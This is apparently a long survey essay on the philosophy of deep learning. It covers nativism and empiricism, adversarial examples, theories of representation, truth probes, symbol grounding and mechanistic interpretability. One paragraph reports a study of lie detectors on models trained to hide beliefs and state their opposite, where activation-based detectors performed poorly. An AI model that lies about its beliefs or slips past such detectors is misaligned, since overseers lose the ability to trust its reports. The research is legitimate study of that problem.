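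Hume claimed that simple ideas derive from sensory impressions, which critics took to mean that the mind merely copies them. Buckner proposes instead that simple concepts first arise when domain-general processes systematically transform sensory impressions. Buckner's wider proposal, a "domain-general modular architecture" (DoGMA), would have separate networks for faculties such as perception, memory, imagination, attention and empathy. Each would process information in its own way, but none would start with innate concepts. Buckner presents this as a hypothesis that evidence could overturn, and acknowledges that no system at the time had all of these parts.

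Rushing and Herrmann (2025), in *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, praise the book for showing how machine learning can inform philosophy, but complain that it never states the DoGMA formally, which makes predictions hard to derive and test. The omission matters because, without a rule for counting domains, we cannot say how general a built-in bias must be for an empiricist to accept it. For example, Buckner counts convolution's bias towards patterns that can appear anywhere as domain-general. That bias suits photographs and sound recordings, but not a table of medical records, in which the third column means something different from the fourth.

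Rushing and Herrmann are also unconvinced that old philosophy can guide engineers. One of Buckner's examples is the medieval philosopher Ibn Sina, who thought the mind processes sensory information in stages of increasing abstraction. Engineers already knew this was a good strategy, and the more detailed theories of memory they draw on come from cognitive science.

### What was built into AlphaZero

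In 2017 the company DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo Zero had reached superhuman strength at Go "starting *tabula rasa*", that is, from a blank slate. A successor, AlphaZero, also mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputed the description. Marcus, a nativist psychologist, writes

cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

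where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate r and k would be zero and a would be minimal.

DeepMind's programs did not meet this standard. The programmers supplied the rules, the layout of the board, the convolutional layers and a procedure for searching through possible moves. They also had AlphaGo Zero use rotated and reflected boards, because a Go position is equivalent to its mirror image. They left this out for chess, where it would have hurt performance. Marcus observes that people made that choice, presumably from their knowledge of the games. DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games was closer to a blank slate, since it started with only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. Marcus suspected that it would have failed at Go, and inferred that AlphaZero owed part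 of its strength to the extra structure. This is plausible, but he reported no experiment testing it.

Buckner replies that an empiricist can accept the search procedure and the convolution, provided that they work equally well in many other domains, and concedes only that fitting the size of the layers to Go is more suspect. Nor does search explain the strength of these programs by itself, since weaker Go programs had used the same kind. With its search switched off, the original AlphaGo still won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated more than 100,000 games per turn, as Buckner reports. (That version of AlphaGo had, however, first trained on human games.)

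Later work has settled part of the dispute. Marcus wrote that AlphaZero could not learn the rules of a game, so programmers had to supply them. In 2019 DeepMind presented MuZero, which learned its own model of what follows from a move. It could therefore search without a copy of the rules, although programmers still supplied the search procedure. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, Go and shogi, and the same method worked for Atari games.

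Marcus also found it ironic that the programs needed to search trees of moves, because nativists have long argued that children need innate machinery for the tree-like structure of sentences. The resemblance is loose, since a procedure for comparing chess moves cannot parse a sentence. The better argument is that success at two-player games in which nothing is hidden does not show that the same equipment would be enough for language or social life.

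### Combining old parts in new ways

Nativists have usually based their case more on language than on games. Neither networks nor symbolic programs guarantee the regularity that Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated with "John loves Mary", so the remaining question is whether networks can learn it.

Robert Hadley set a demanding test, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A network should understand "Mary loves John" even if "Mary" was never the subject of a sentence in its training data. In 2018 João Loula, Marco Baroni and Brenden Lake trained networks on simple commands, such as "jump around left", which means to jump left four times. The networks correctly interpreted "jump around right", which was not in the training data. But they did very badly on commands longer than those in training. According to the encyclopedia, this suggests that they could not build the meaning of a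 complex expression from the meanings of its parts.

This turned out to be a limit of those networks. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google tested a large language model on commands of the same kind, and it got at least 99% right, including the long ones. They gave it only 14 worked examples showing how to split a long command into shorter ones and solve them in turn.

A follower of Fodor and Pylyshyn can answer that splitting an expression into symbols and recombining them is what they said a mind has to do, and that they never denied a network could implement such a process. But this answer gives up part of what nativists wanted from the argument, because if a network can learn from text to manipulate symbols, then thought could be symbolic even if nothing about the symbols is innate.

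### Pictures that fool networks

Small changes to a picture, almost invisible to people, can make a network confidently misclassify it. In a well-known case, researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a panda, and the network then labelled it a gibbon. Such adversarial images often fool other networks, even ones with different designs and training data. This is a problem for the view that networks form categories the way people do.

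In 2018 Buckner suggested that these failures may fall outside what a model of perception has to explain, just as a theory of grammar need not predict the mistakes people make when they are short of oxygen. This defence works only if networks and people rely on the same features in ordinary pictures, but a 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggested that they do not.

Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each picture in an ordinary training set until a trained network assigned it to a different, randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone, almost all of which a person would consider mislabelled, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got about 63% right on the CIFAR-10 collection, where guessing would score 10%.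 Only the slight alterations connected the label "cat" with cats, so they must have contained patterns that real photographs of cats share. The first network misclassified the altered pictures because it relied on predictive patterns that people do not notice.

Buckner responded in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artifacts for Deep Learning* (2020) that these patterns may be artefacts, produced when a network processes a real regularity in the data. Lens flare in a photograph is comparable. The streak of light was not in the scene, but someone who knows how lenses work can use it to tell where the sun was. We need to know how the networks' patterns arise before we dismiss them as errors or accept them as discoveries.

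This is a good answer to the charge that networks merely make mistakes, but it does not show that they abstract as people do. If a network recognises cats partly by patterns that people cannot see, it arrives at the same categories using different features. Researchers can reduce the difference by including altered pictures in the training data with their original labels, which makes networks depend more on features that people recognise. But they are then adding a preference that people apparently already have, whether from birth or from experience.

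### Imagination

*Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, a 2024 conference commentary on Buckner's book, challenges the book's account of imagination. Hume thought that hearing a bell could bring food to mind because the two had often occurred together. Fodor asked how this history of pairings could affect what someone thinks now. Buckner's answer relies on networks that generate pictures, but the commentary points out that turning the general idea of a bell into an image of a bell doesn't explain the step from bell to food. The objection is fair, but it counts more against Buckner's choice of example than against networks in general, because when a network is trained on such pairings, they change its weights and so affect its later output.

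The other objection is that models often fail on new combinations of objects and relations. The commentary cites tests of CLIP, a model many image generators relied on, which links pictures with captions. It matched pictures with phrases such as "red cube" more than 92% of the time. With two objects, as in "red cube and blue sphere", it got 31.4% of new combinations right, and with relations such as "cube behind cylinder" it got none. In another study, people judged that only 22% of the pictures made by the image generator DALL-E 2 matched descriptions of relations such as "monkey touching an iguana".

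These results are from 2023 and concern an older generation of models. In March 2025 OpenAI released an image generator with a different design, and reported that it could handle 10 to 20 objects in one picture without mixing up their properties and relations. The commentary's conclusion that no known kind of transformer was likely to explain human imagination therefore looks premature. But its point that a model of human learning should train on the sort of experience people have still applies to newer models. If engineers adjust the training data until a network succeeds, they may learn little about how people do the same task.

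### From a sufficient method to the human one

Many arguments for innate ideas have the form "no general learning method could acquire this ability from experience, so people must be born with it". A network that acquires the ability by a general method refutes the premise, which removes one of the main reasons for rejecting empiricism. But people may not acquire the ability the same way. Buckner accepts this, and distinguishes a "proof of concept" from the stronger claim that networks reveal how human minds work.

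Children hear at most about 100 million words by the age of 13, while developers train large language models on trillions. The success of these models shows that a learner can acquire grammar from an enormous amount of text without an innate grammar, but not yet that a child could do so from the language children hear. Networks trained on a similar amount of language would be a fairer test.

It is also unclear what in a person corresponds to a network's training. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) attributes the success of image networks to biases that suit the physical world, as Batterman and Woodward do. Engineers took some of these biases from the visual systems of animals, which evolution had shaped. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can even treat a network's training as a stand-in for evolution. The trained weights would then correspond to what a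 baby is born with, and the same successful network would illustrate nativism.

To support the stronger claim, researchers have to compare networks with brains. Activity in the layers of image networks does correlate with activity along the brain's visual pathway. But according to Buckner, the networks copied a difference in wiring that Hubel and Wiesel had supposed between simple and complex cells, and neuroscientists found in 2004 that the cells do not differ in that way. Buckner replies that brains and networks may still share a more abstract mechanism, which alternates linear steps, such as filtering, with non-linear ones, such as thresholding and pooling. This may well be true, but nearly every deep network alternates such steps, including ones nobody would offer as models of vision, so the similarity is weak evidence about how people form categories.

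Comparing the errors that networks and people make is a stricter test. In a 2018 study that Buckner cites, image networks predicted which kinds of object people tend to confuse, but the errors of rhesus monkeys better predicted which individual pictures people found difficult. Such studies can help to establish whether people see as networks do, but not whether newborns already have concepts of objects or number, as many nativists believe. Answering that question requires experiments with infants, and Buckner notes that some of the best-known results in that field have failed to replicate.

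## When does a network's internal state represent something?

Researchers who compare networks with brains usually assume that a network's internal states represent what is in a picture. Engineers often use "represent" so loosely that this is trivially true, because they count any pattern of activations as a representation of the input that produced it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare this usage with others in neuroscience and philosophy. They point out that if carrying information about something is enough to represent it, a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is, and green leaves represent past sunlight.

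The loose usage is harmless when engineers only want to compare the mathematical properties of layers, but it doesn't allow for a representation to be wrong. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing glasses that flip the view, who reaches left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that this person's visual system misrepresents where the object is. Yet its activity carries as much information about the object's position as before, so we cannot describe the error in terms of information alone.

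Baker and colleagues distinguish two stricter senses of "representation". The first requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that later stages could easily process. The second requires later stages to actually use it. Philosophers usually mean the second, and Williams and colleagues suspect that engineers chose the word because they assume that later stages do use the information in activations.

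Even if a state's function is to carry information, we still need to know what makes it about one thing rather than another. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) illustrate the problem with the example of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a network gave her a credit score of 550. The bank tells her that the number measures her creditworthiness, but she wants to know what makes it mean that. She can't find the answer in the network's 150,000 or so connections, because no part of the arithmetic is labelled as being about credit. The bank adds that the same starting program, trained on other data, could have ended up assessing people's politics or taste in films.

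### Correlation and the disjunction problem

Suppose an image network learns to label animals from 1,000 photographs, half of which contain cows. One unit in a middle layer is active in exactly 500 of them:

| Photograph | Number | Unit active |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 480 | 456 (95%) |
| Cow somewhere else | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Grass without a cow | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Neither | 400 | 6 (1.5%) |

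It can be unclear whether a single unit represents cows, grass or something else. Real networks more often represent things with patterns across many units, but the problem is the same.

On informational theories, a state represents what it carries information about. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) describe several versions in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. According to the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that a cow is present only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability of a cow is 1. Our unit fails this test, because only 464 of the 500 photographs that activate it contain a cow. Other versions require only that the state make a cow more likely. The unit's activity raises the probability of a cow from 50% to 92.8%, but it also raises the probability of grass from 58% to 97.2%.

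We might pick the candidate that correlates most closely with the unit, but which one that is depends on how we measure correlation. One measure is how often the candidate is present when the unit is active. Another is mutual information, which is how much learning the unit's state reduces our uncertainty about the candidate on average, measured in bits.

| Candidate content | Present when the unit is active | Mutual information |
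|---|---|---|
| Cow | 92.8% | 0.63 bits |
| Grass | 97.2% | 0.54 bits |
| Cow on grass | 91.2% | 0.65 bits |
| Cow or grass | 98.8% | 0.55 bits |

The first measure favours "cow or grass" and the second "cow on grass". Neither favours "cow".

Jerry Fodor showed that choosing a different measure does not solve the problem. A representation has to be capable of being wrong. Suppose the unit becomes active in response to an empty meadow. If it represents cows, this is a mistake. But if it represents whatever activates it, its content is "cow or empty meadow" and it has made no mistake. The same reasoning applies to a horse in bad light, or anything else that activates the unit, so on this theory no representation is ever wrong. This is called the disjunction problem, after the logician's term for an "or" statement.

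*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a further difficulty that Fodor raised. A cow affects the unit only through reflected light and then pixels. The unit's activity correlates with the cow, the light and the pixels, and we cannot tell from the correlations which of them it is about.

### Structure, role and interpretation

On structural theories, representations work like maps. The distances between points on a map correspond to the distances between towns, and each point stands for a town because of its position relative to the other points. A single unit has too little structure for this, but a layer might have enough. Suppose the layer's activations for cows lie close to those for buffalo, further from those for horses and very far from those for trucks. The distances between the activations then correspond to how much cows differ from the other things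 in the photographs.

There is evidence of this kind of structure in language models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) cites an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed models a few colour words with the numerical codes that screens use for those colours, then asked for the codes of other colour words. GPT-3, trained only on text, did well. This suggests that its internal states for colour words are arranged much like the colours themselves.

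But one structure can match several things. Cows and buffalo may be close together in our layer because the animals look alike or because both usually stand on grass. Landau and Keren discuss a more ambitious claim, the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" of Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024). Huh and colleagues measured which inputs different models treat as similar, found that larger and better models agree more, and suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that larger models also offer more opportunities for accidental agreement. When they corrected for this, much of the convergence disappeared, although some agreement about local structure remained. Even if two models agreed perfectly, both could be representing the grass rather than the animals' appearance.

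Functional-role theories instead hold that what a state represents depends on what it does inside the system. Our unit represents cows if it raises the score for "cow", lowers the score for "truck" and otherwise behaves as a cow-representation should. These theories have the advantage of making a state's use central. But suppose a second network were trained from the same starting weights, with the same labels, on photographs of lifelike model cows that matched the original photographs pixel for pixel. The two networks would end up with the same weights and therefore the same internal roles, though the second had no connection with any real cow. If we think the two networks' states represent different things, the difference must come from outside the networks.

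Interpretationists start from the whole system and ascribe the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of its behaviour. Donald Davidson and David Lewis both thought this requires charity, which for Davidson meant assuming that whoever we interpret is mostly right about obvious things. Suppose our classifier answers "cow" exactly when the unit is active. It makes 72 mistakes in 1,000 photographs if we interpret its answers as judgements about cows, and 68 if we interpret them as judgements about cows on grass. Charity therefore slightly favours the second interpretation, even though nobody intended it.

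We could settle what a person believes by watching what they do next, but a classifier takes no further action after it outputs a label. Language models produce more behavior to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein think the question is whether the models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals, and they found the evidence from games suggestive but inconclusive. Interpretationism may be a good theory of belief, but we can't use it to determine what a particular unit represents.

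### What training selected for

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Their function is to pump, because pumping, not the noise, helped animals with hearts survive. Teleosemantics applies the same idea to representations. On the classical version, associated with Ruth Millikan, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and its history determines that function. Teleosemantics allows for error because a state can fail to indicate what it is supposed to, just as a heart that stops pumping still has the function of pumping.

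During training, our unit's activity raised the score for "cow", which lowered the loss in the 464 photographs with cows, including eight without grass. In the 30 photographs of empty meadows, the same activity raised the loss. Training kept the unit's connections because its activity correlated with cows, and responding to grass helped only to the extent that grass appeared with cows. This history gives the unit the function of indicating cows, so its response to an empty meadow is an error.

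Suppose the programmers had labelled the same photographs by terrain, and training had produced a unit with the same pattern of activity. That unit would have the function of indicating grass. Its response to an empty meadow would be correct, and its response to a cow on a beach would be a mistake. The two units have identical correlations but different contents, which the informational theories could not explain.

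It remains uncertain whether the unit's function is to indicate cows or things that people label as cows, because training would have rewarded the same activity for a photograph of a plastic cow labeled "cow". Supporters of teleosemantics disagree in a similar way about frogs, which snap at almost any small, dark, moving thing. Millikan's theory implies that the frog's internal state represents food, because catching food is what helped frogs survive. On Karen Neander's theory, it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system has the function of responding to such things. Our unit might similarly represent a brown-and-white patch on a green background on Neander's approach.

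### Swampman

The best-known objection to theories of this kind comes from Davidson's 1987 thought experiment. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. This "Swampman" walks and talks like the original, but it has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything. If content depends on history, none of its internal states are about anything, which many people find hard to believe.

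A network would be in the same position if a random number generator happened to produce weights identical to those of our trained classifier. The new network would label every photograph as the trained one does, and no experiment could distinguish the two, yet according to teleosemantics only the trained network represents cows. Defenders of the theory can reply that history often matters in this way, since a piece of paper that exactly matches a banknote by accident is not money.

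Nicholas Shea has a more flexible reply. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) summarises his theory, which begins with what he calls task functions, robust behaviours that evolution or learning has stabilised. A component represents a condition if it carries information about that condition and this information helps to explain how the system performs its task function. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but they acquire some as Swampman interacts with its surroundings and learns from its successes and failures. The accidental network would likewise begin to represent cows if engineers kept training it.

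Selection can give a network the right kind of history, just as learning can. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues drew random weights until they found a network with low loss. They never adjusted that network, but they kept it because it classified well.

On Shea's account, then, a trained network's states represent whatever they had to track for the network to succeed at what training rewarded. It is fairly clear what that was for our classifier, but less clear for a chatbot. Harding notes that developers train language models in stages with different objectives, so a state may acquire one function in the first stage and another later. It is also unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt counts as training, since it changes the model's behaviour without changing any weights.

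### Harding's three tests

Harding takes three conditions that philosophers widely accept and turns them into experiments. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

A probe can test for information. If Z is whether a photograph contains a cow and h is the network's activations, the information that h carries about Z is

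I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about Z and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. On average, the usual loss for a probe cannot be lower than H(Z | h). If half of the photographs contain cows, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.4 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.6 bits about cows.

To test for use, researchers alter the activations so that a probe for cows gives less certain answers, while probes for every other property give the same answers as before. If the network's output gets worse, it was using the information about cows. Leaving the other properties alone is hard. Harding gives the example of a language model that correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" in a sentence about a man with some children. Researchers might erase the information about which nouns are singular and see the preference disappear.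 But if they had also scrambled the information about which noun was the subject, they would be wrong to conclude that the model was using the information about which nouns are singular. Similarly, an intervention meant to remove cows from our network's activations might remove grass too.

The test for misrepresentation is to correct the suspected mistake, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the output improves. Harding imagines a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher who suspects that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, the model should become more likely to accept the sentence when the researcher changes the activations so that probes identify "waltzes" as a noun.

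No experiment can meet these conditions perfectly, because researchers can't check every probe or every other property. Harding therefore accepts that representation comes in degrees.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's tests are relative to a task, which makes their results less general. It also rejects the misrepresentation test, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves.

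Our cow unit suggests a reason to keep both features. Suppose the network labels an empty meadow "cow". If the unit's activity means "cow or grass", it is true of the meadow and there is nothing to correct, so this content does not explain the wrong answer. If it means "cow", correcting the activity should also correct the answer. The test can therefore help us choose between contents, but only if we know that the network's task is to label animals, because the same response would have been right if the task were to label terrain.

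### The search for beliefs

Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly tried to find out what language models believe by training probes to recognise true statements. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why anyone would look for beliefs inside a model. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings and might not care about money if it could. On the other hand, researchers can read and edit every activation, which they cannot do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state is more like a belief the better it meets four criteria:

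- Accuracy: on questions where the model should know the answer, what researchers decode from the state is mostly true.
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs are roughly consistent with one another and do not change when someone rephrases a statement.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to output.

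Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who trained the early probes described at the beginning, relied on accuracy alone. Their statements included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance. It stayed low even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences. A probe that had learned only which words usually appear together could behave like this, since "Paris", "capital" and "France" appear together whether or not the sentence contains "not".

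Collin Burns and colleagues had tried coherence instead. They gave their probe no labels and trained it to make its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one, by minimising

[p(statement) + p(negation) − 1]²

together with a penalty for answering 50% to everything. This probe also proved fragile when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on negated sentences. The formula is easy to satisfy without tracking truth. A probe that gives 0.9 to a true statement and 0.1 to its negation scores perfectly on it, but so does one that gives 0.1 and 0.9. Herrmann and Levinstein add that properties such as "most Westerners believe this" would also pass.

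Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then tested whether a model uses such information. They found a direction in the activations that separated true statements from false ones, and shifted the activations along it while the model was judging a statement. This could make the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false, which is good evidence that it uses this information when asked to judge truth. The result doesn't show that the model uses the same information for anything else. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a broader test, in which researchers would push the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, ask it what to take out in the rain, and see whether it now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella.

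Marks and Tegmark also found that the direction for truth could differ between positive and negative statements about the same cities, which counts against uniformity. Later results are mixed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which probes trained on a single data set lost about 25% of their accuracy on new kinds of data, while probes trained on more than 40 data sets generalised well. It proposes that models contain some directions that work for all kinds of truth and others that work in only one domain. But *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes did much worse when judging a statement required even a few extra steps, and *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrases and typing errors can make them less accurate.

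The hardest case for a probe is a model that says the opposite of what it believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs. Cooney verified these beliefs from the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Every detector that relied on activations did much worse on these models than on models simply told to lie. A detector that read the written reasoning still reached 82% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers), partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe.

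Language models have internal states that carry information about truth and affect some of their answers, but researchers have not yet shown that any one state meets all four criteria well. A model might instead track truth in different ways for different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein would then say that it has beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of truth. An interpretationist could ascribe beliefs to it either way, if doing so made good sense of its behaviour.

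### Can text alone connect a system to the world?

Our classifier receives pictures of cows, but many language models have learned only from text. This raises what Stevan Harnad, writing in 1990 about programs that manipulate symbols, called the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find that each definition leads to more symbols, and nothing connects a symbol to what it stands for. People can interpret the output of a program in the same position, but then the meaning comes from them.

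Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the same problem arises for networks, which process vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. They distinguish five senses of grounding, in which a word is connected to things in the world, to sights and movements, to other words, to an understanding shared by speakers, or to a store of knowledge. Only the first, referential grounding, answers Harnad's question, because the others connect one representation to another.

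Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to dispute the intuitive view that a system needs senses to be connected to the world. Suppose implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and engineers train a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network has far richer data, but it still only predicts the next item in a file and has no more direct contact with the world than a language model does.

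In a 2026 post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière summarise their solution, which is close to Shea's theory. To represent something in the world, a state must carry information about it and must have been selected, by evolution, learning or training, for carrying that information. Text can supply the information indirectly, since the people who wrote it had seen cows and rainstorms. People also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly.

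They argue that the selection can come from fine-tuning, the later training that makes chatbots more helpful and accurate. For example, suppose one of a model's internal states carries information about cows and helps it to answer that cows have four stomach compartments. If training rewards that answer because it is correct, the state persists partly because cows do have four compartments. More tentatively, they think that training to predict text may sometimes be enough, especially in a domain with strict rules such as a board game, where keeping track of the board helps to predict the next move.

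This also answers the common objection that a language model can't represent the world because its developers only trained it to predict words. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and people came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce.

The argument from fine-tuning is weaker when human raters supply the reward. Raters can only reward what they think is accurate, so a state that tracks their opinions would do as well as one that tracks the facts, except where the raters know better than the text. Fodor's problem therefore returns in a new form, because the state could represent either "true" or "what raters accept". The objection is weaker when a program can check the answers, but this is possible for fewer subjects.

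Other critics doubt that the solution achieves enough. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the problem unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions the value of such grounding if it is no evidence of understanding. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the 2026 post, objected that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour.

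Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept much of this. They say that a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding language, so it would not be absurd for a simple controller to have one or two such states. They also raise the possibility that a language model's contents are partly alien, because training rewards it for distinctions that people do not make. Our unit could be a modest example if no English word matches the best description of what it tracks.

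### Explaining networks without representations

Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, think it is a mistake to look for representations in networks at all. In an ordinary computer, the programmer decides what each symbol stands for. In a network, people assign meanings only to the inputs and outputs, and training determines what happens in between. Beckmann and colleagues think this suggests that a system can compute without representing anything. In their view, researchers who find symbols in the middle layers are bringing in a philosophical picture of the mind as a computer that manipulates stand-ins for an external world. They would rather describe networks with concepts from phenomenology, the philosophical approach based on careful description of human experience.

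Engineers routinely take the activations from one of the last layers of an image network and use them as the input for a different task, so an engineer might object that representations are plainly useful. Beckmann and colleagues reply that these activations are representations for the engineer, who chose to use them that way. Each set of activations corresponds to one particular picture, not to a general property such as being a cow, and nobody can recover the picture exactly from them.

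They are right that a state's usefulness to an engineer does not establish that it represents anything for the network. Tree rings are useful to climate scientists, but the tree does not use them. The point that the picture cannot be recovered is less convincing, because the word "cow" represents cows even though nobody can reconstruct a particular cow from it. None of the theories of content discussed here requires symbols, or a programmer to assign meanings to them.

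Harding takes seriously the possibility that all talk of representation in these models is misleading. Perhaps we can explain a network's behaviour only by describing its arithmetic or by describing which outputs go with which inputs, and no description between those two levels is accurate. Interventions can help to decide this. If our unit represents cows, correcting its activity should change the network's answer in the same way for a meadow, a golf course and a football pitch. If the answers changed haphazardly, it would be better to describe the arithmetic than to say that the unit represents cows.

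## What counts as an explanation of a trained network?

Researchers can always describe a trained network by its arithmetic, because they can read every weight. A network small enough to check by hand shows why such a description may explain very little. The network computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. For inputs x and y, its two middle units compute

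a = max(0, x + y) and b = max(0, x + y − 1),

and its output is a − 2b.

| Inputs | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both are 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Anyone can use these formulas to calculate the right output without understanding how the network gets it. To understand how, it helps to know that a is active when at least one input is 1, b is active only when both are, and b then cancels a. Nobody can find facts like these by reading through billions of weights. As Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) put it in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, even complete knowledge of a network's smallest parts leaves its behaviour opaque.

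According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), scientists expect an explanation of how something works to be correct, leave out irrelevant factors, and make sense to people with the right background. A list of a network's weights is correct, but it fails the other two standards. An explanation can also say too little. It doesn't help to say that a powder causes hallucinations because it has a hallucinogenic power, or that a network answers "dog" because it recognises dogs.

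### Parts, activities and interventions

These answers leave out what philosophers of science call a mechanism. *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces regular changes. Later definitions are looser, and a widely adopted one requires only parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for some phenomenon. In the greenhouse effect, for example, sunlight warms the Earth, the Earth gives off infrared radiation, and gases in the atmosphere absorb it. In the exclusive-or network, the parts are a and b, which each detect something about the inputs, and they are organised so that the output subtracts one from the other.

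A mechanism is always a mechanism for a particular phenomenon, and the phenomenon determines which parts belong to the mechanism. An explanation of why a classifier labels most dogs correctly may involve different parts from an explanation of why it labels a dog on a beach "cat". Williams and colleagues therefore think it is a mistake to contrast the study of mechanisms with the study of behaviour. Researchers need careful tests of what a network does, including its errors in unusual cases, to know what to explain and which mechanisms they can rule out.

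A mechanistic explanation also has to support interventions. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it, and holding the needle up would not prevent the storm. The philosopher James Woodward argues that a model of a mechanism must show how the mechanism's overall output would change if someone changed its parts.

We can use this requirement to choose between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Another explanation might be that a = 1 means "exactly one input is 1", so that a already contains the answer and b does nothing important. This fits all four inputs as well as the original explanation does. To test it, we can run the network with one input at 1, which gives a = 1 and b = 0, and then replace b with the value it has when both inputs are 1. The answer should stay at 1 if the new explanation is right, but become 0 if b cancels a, as the original explanation says.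 The output is 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as 0 if we treat any output above 0.5 as 1 and everything else as 0, so the original explanation predicts the result correctly.

In an interchange intervention, researchers run a network on one input, replace one of its internal states with the value it takes on another input, and compare the result with what an explanation predicts.

### Why single units make poor parts

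Each unit in the exclusive-or network has a clear function, but this is uncommon in large networks, especially language models. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A unit in a well-known image network responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such units are called polysemantic. They make poor parts for a mechanistic explanation because intervening on the second unit, for example, would affect how the network handles both cats and cars.

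In some layers, the units have no special status. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that if no fixed function acts on the units separately, we can rotate all the activations and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate. The network then computes the same outputs even though every unit has a different value, so nothing about the computation makes the old units better parts than the new ones.

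Elhage and colleagues suggest looking for directions instead. A direction is a fixed combination of activations, such as three parts of one unit to one part of another. A feature is a property of the input, such as mentioning a cow. A layer with 500 units can have at most 500 mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can store more features than that if the directions overlap a little. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

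### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two units, and the network has to keep track of whether a text mentions cows, cars or clouds. We can draw the two activations as a point on a plane and give each feature a direction of length 1:

cows = (1, 0), cars = (−0.5, 0.87), clouds = (−0.5, −0.87).

These directions are 120 degrees apart, like lines from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. To store several features, the network adds their directions. To measure a feature, it multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results.

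If the text mentions only cows, the activations are (1, 0). The measurement is 1 for cows, which is correct, but −0.5 for both cars and clouds, which should be 0. These false readings are interference. The network can remove them with the common function that turns negative numbers into zero, but this doesn't always work:

| Text mentions | Activations | Measured for cows, cars, clouds | With negatives set to zero |
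|---|---|---|---|
| Cows | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cows and cars | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

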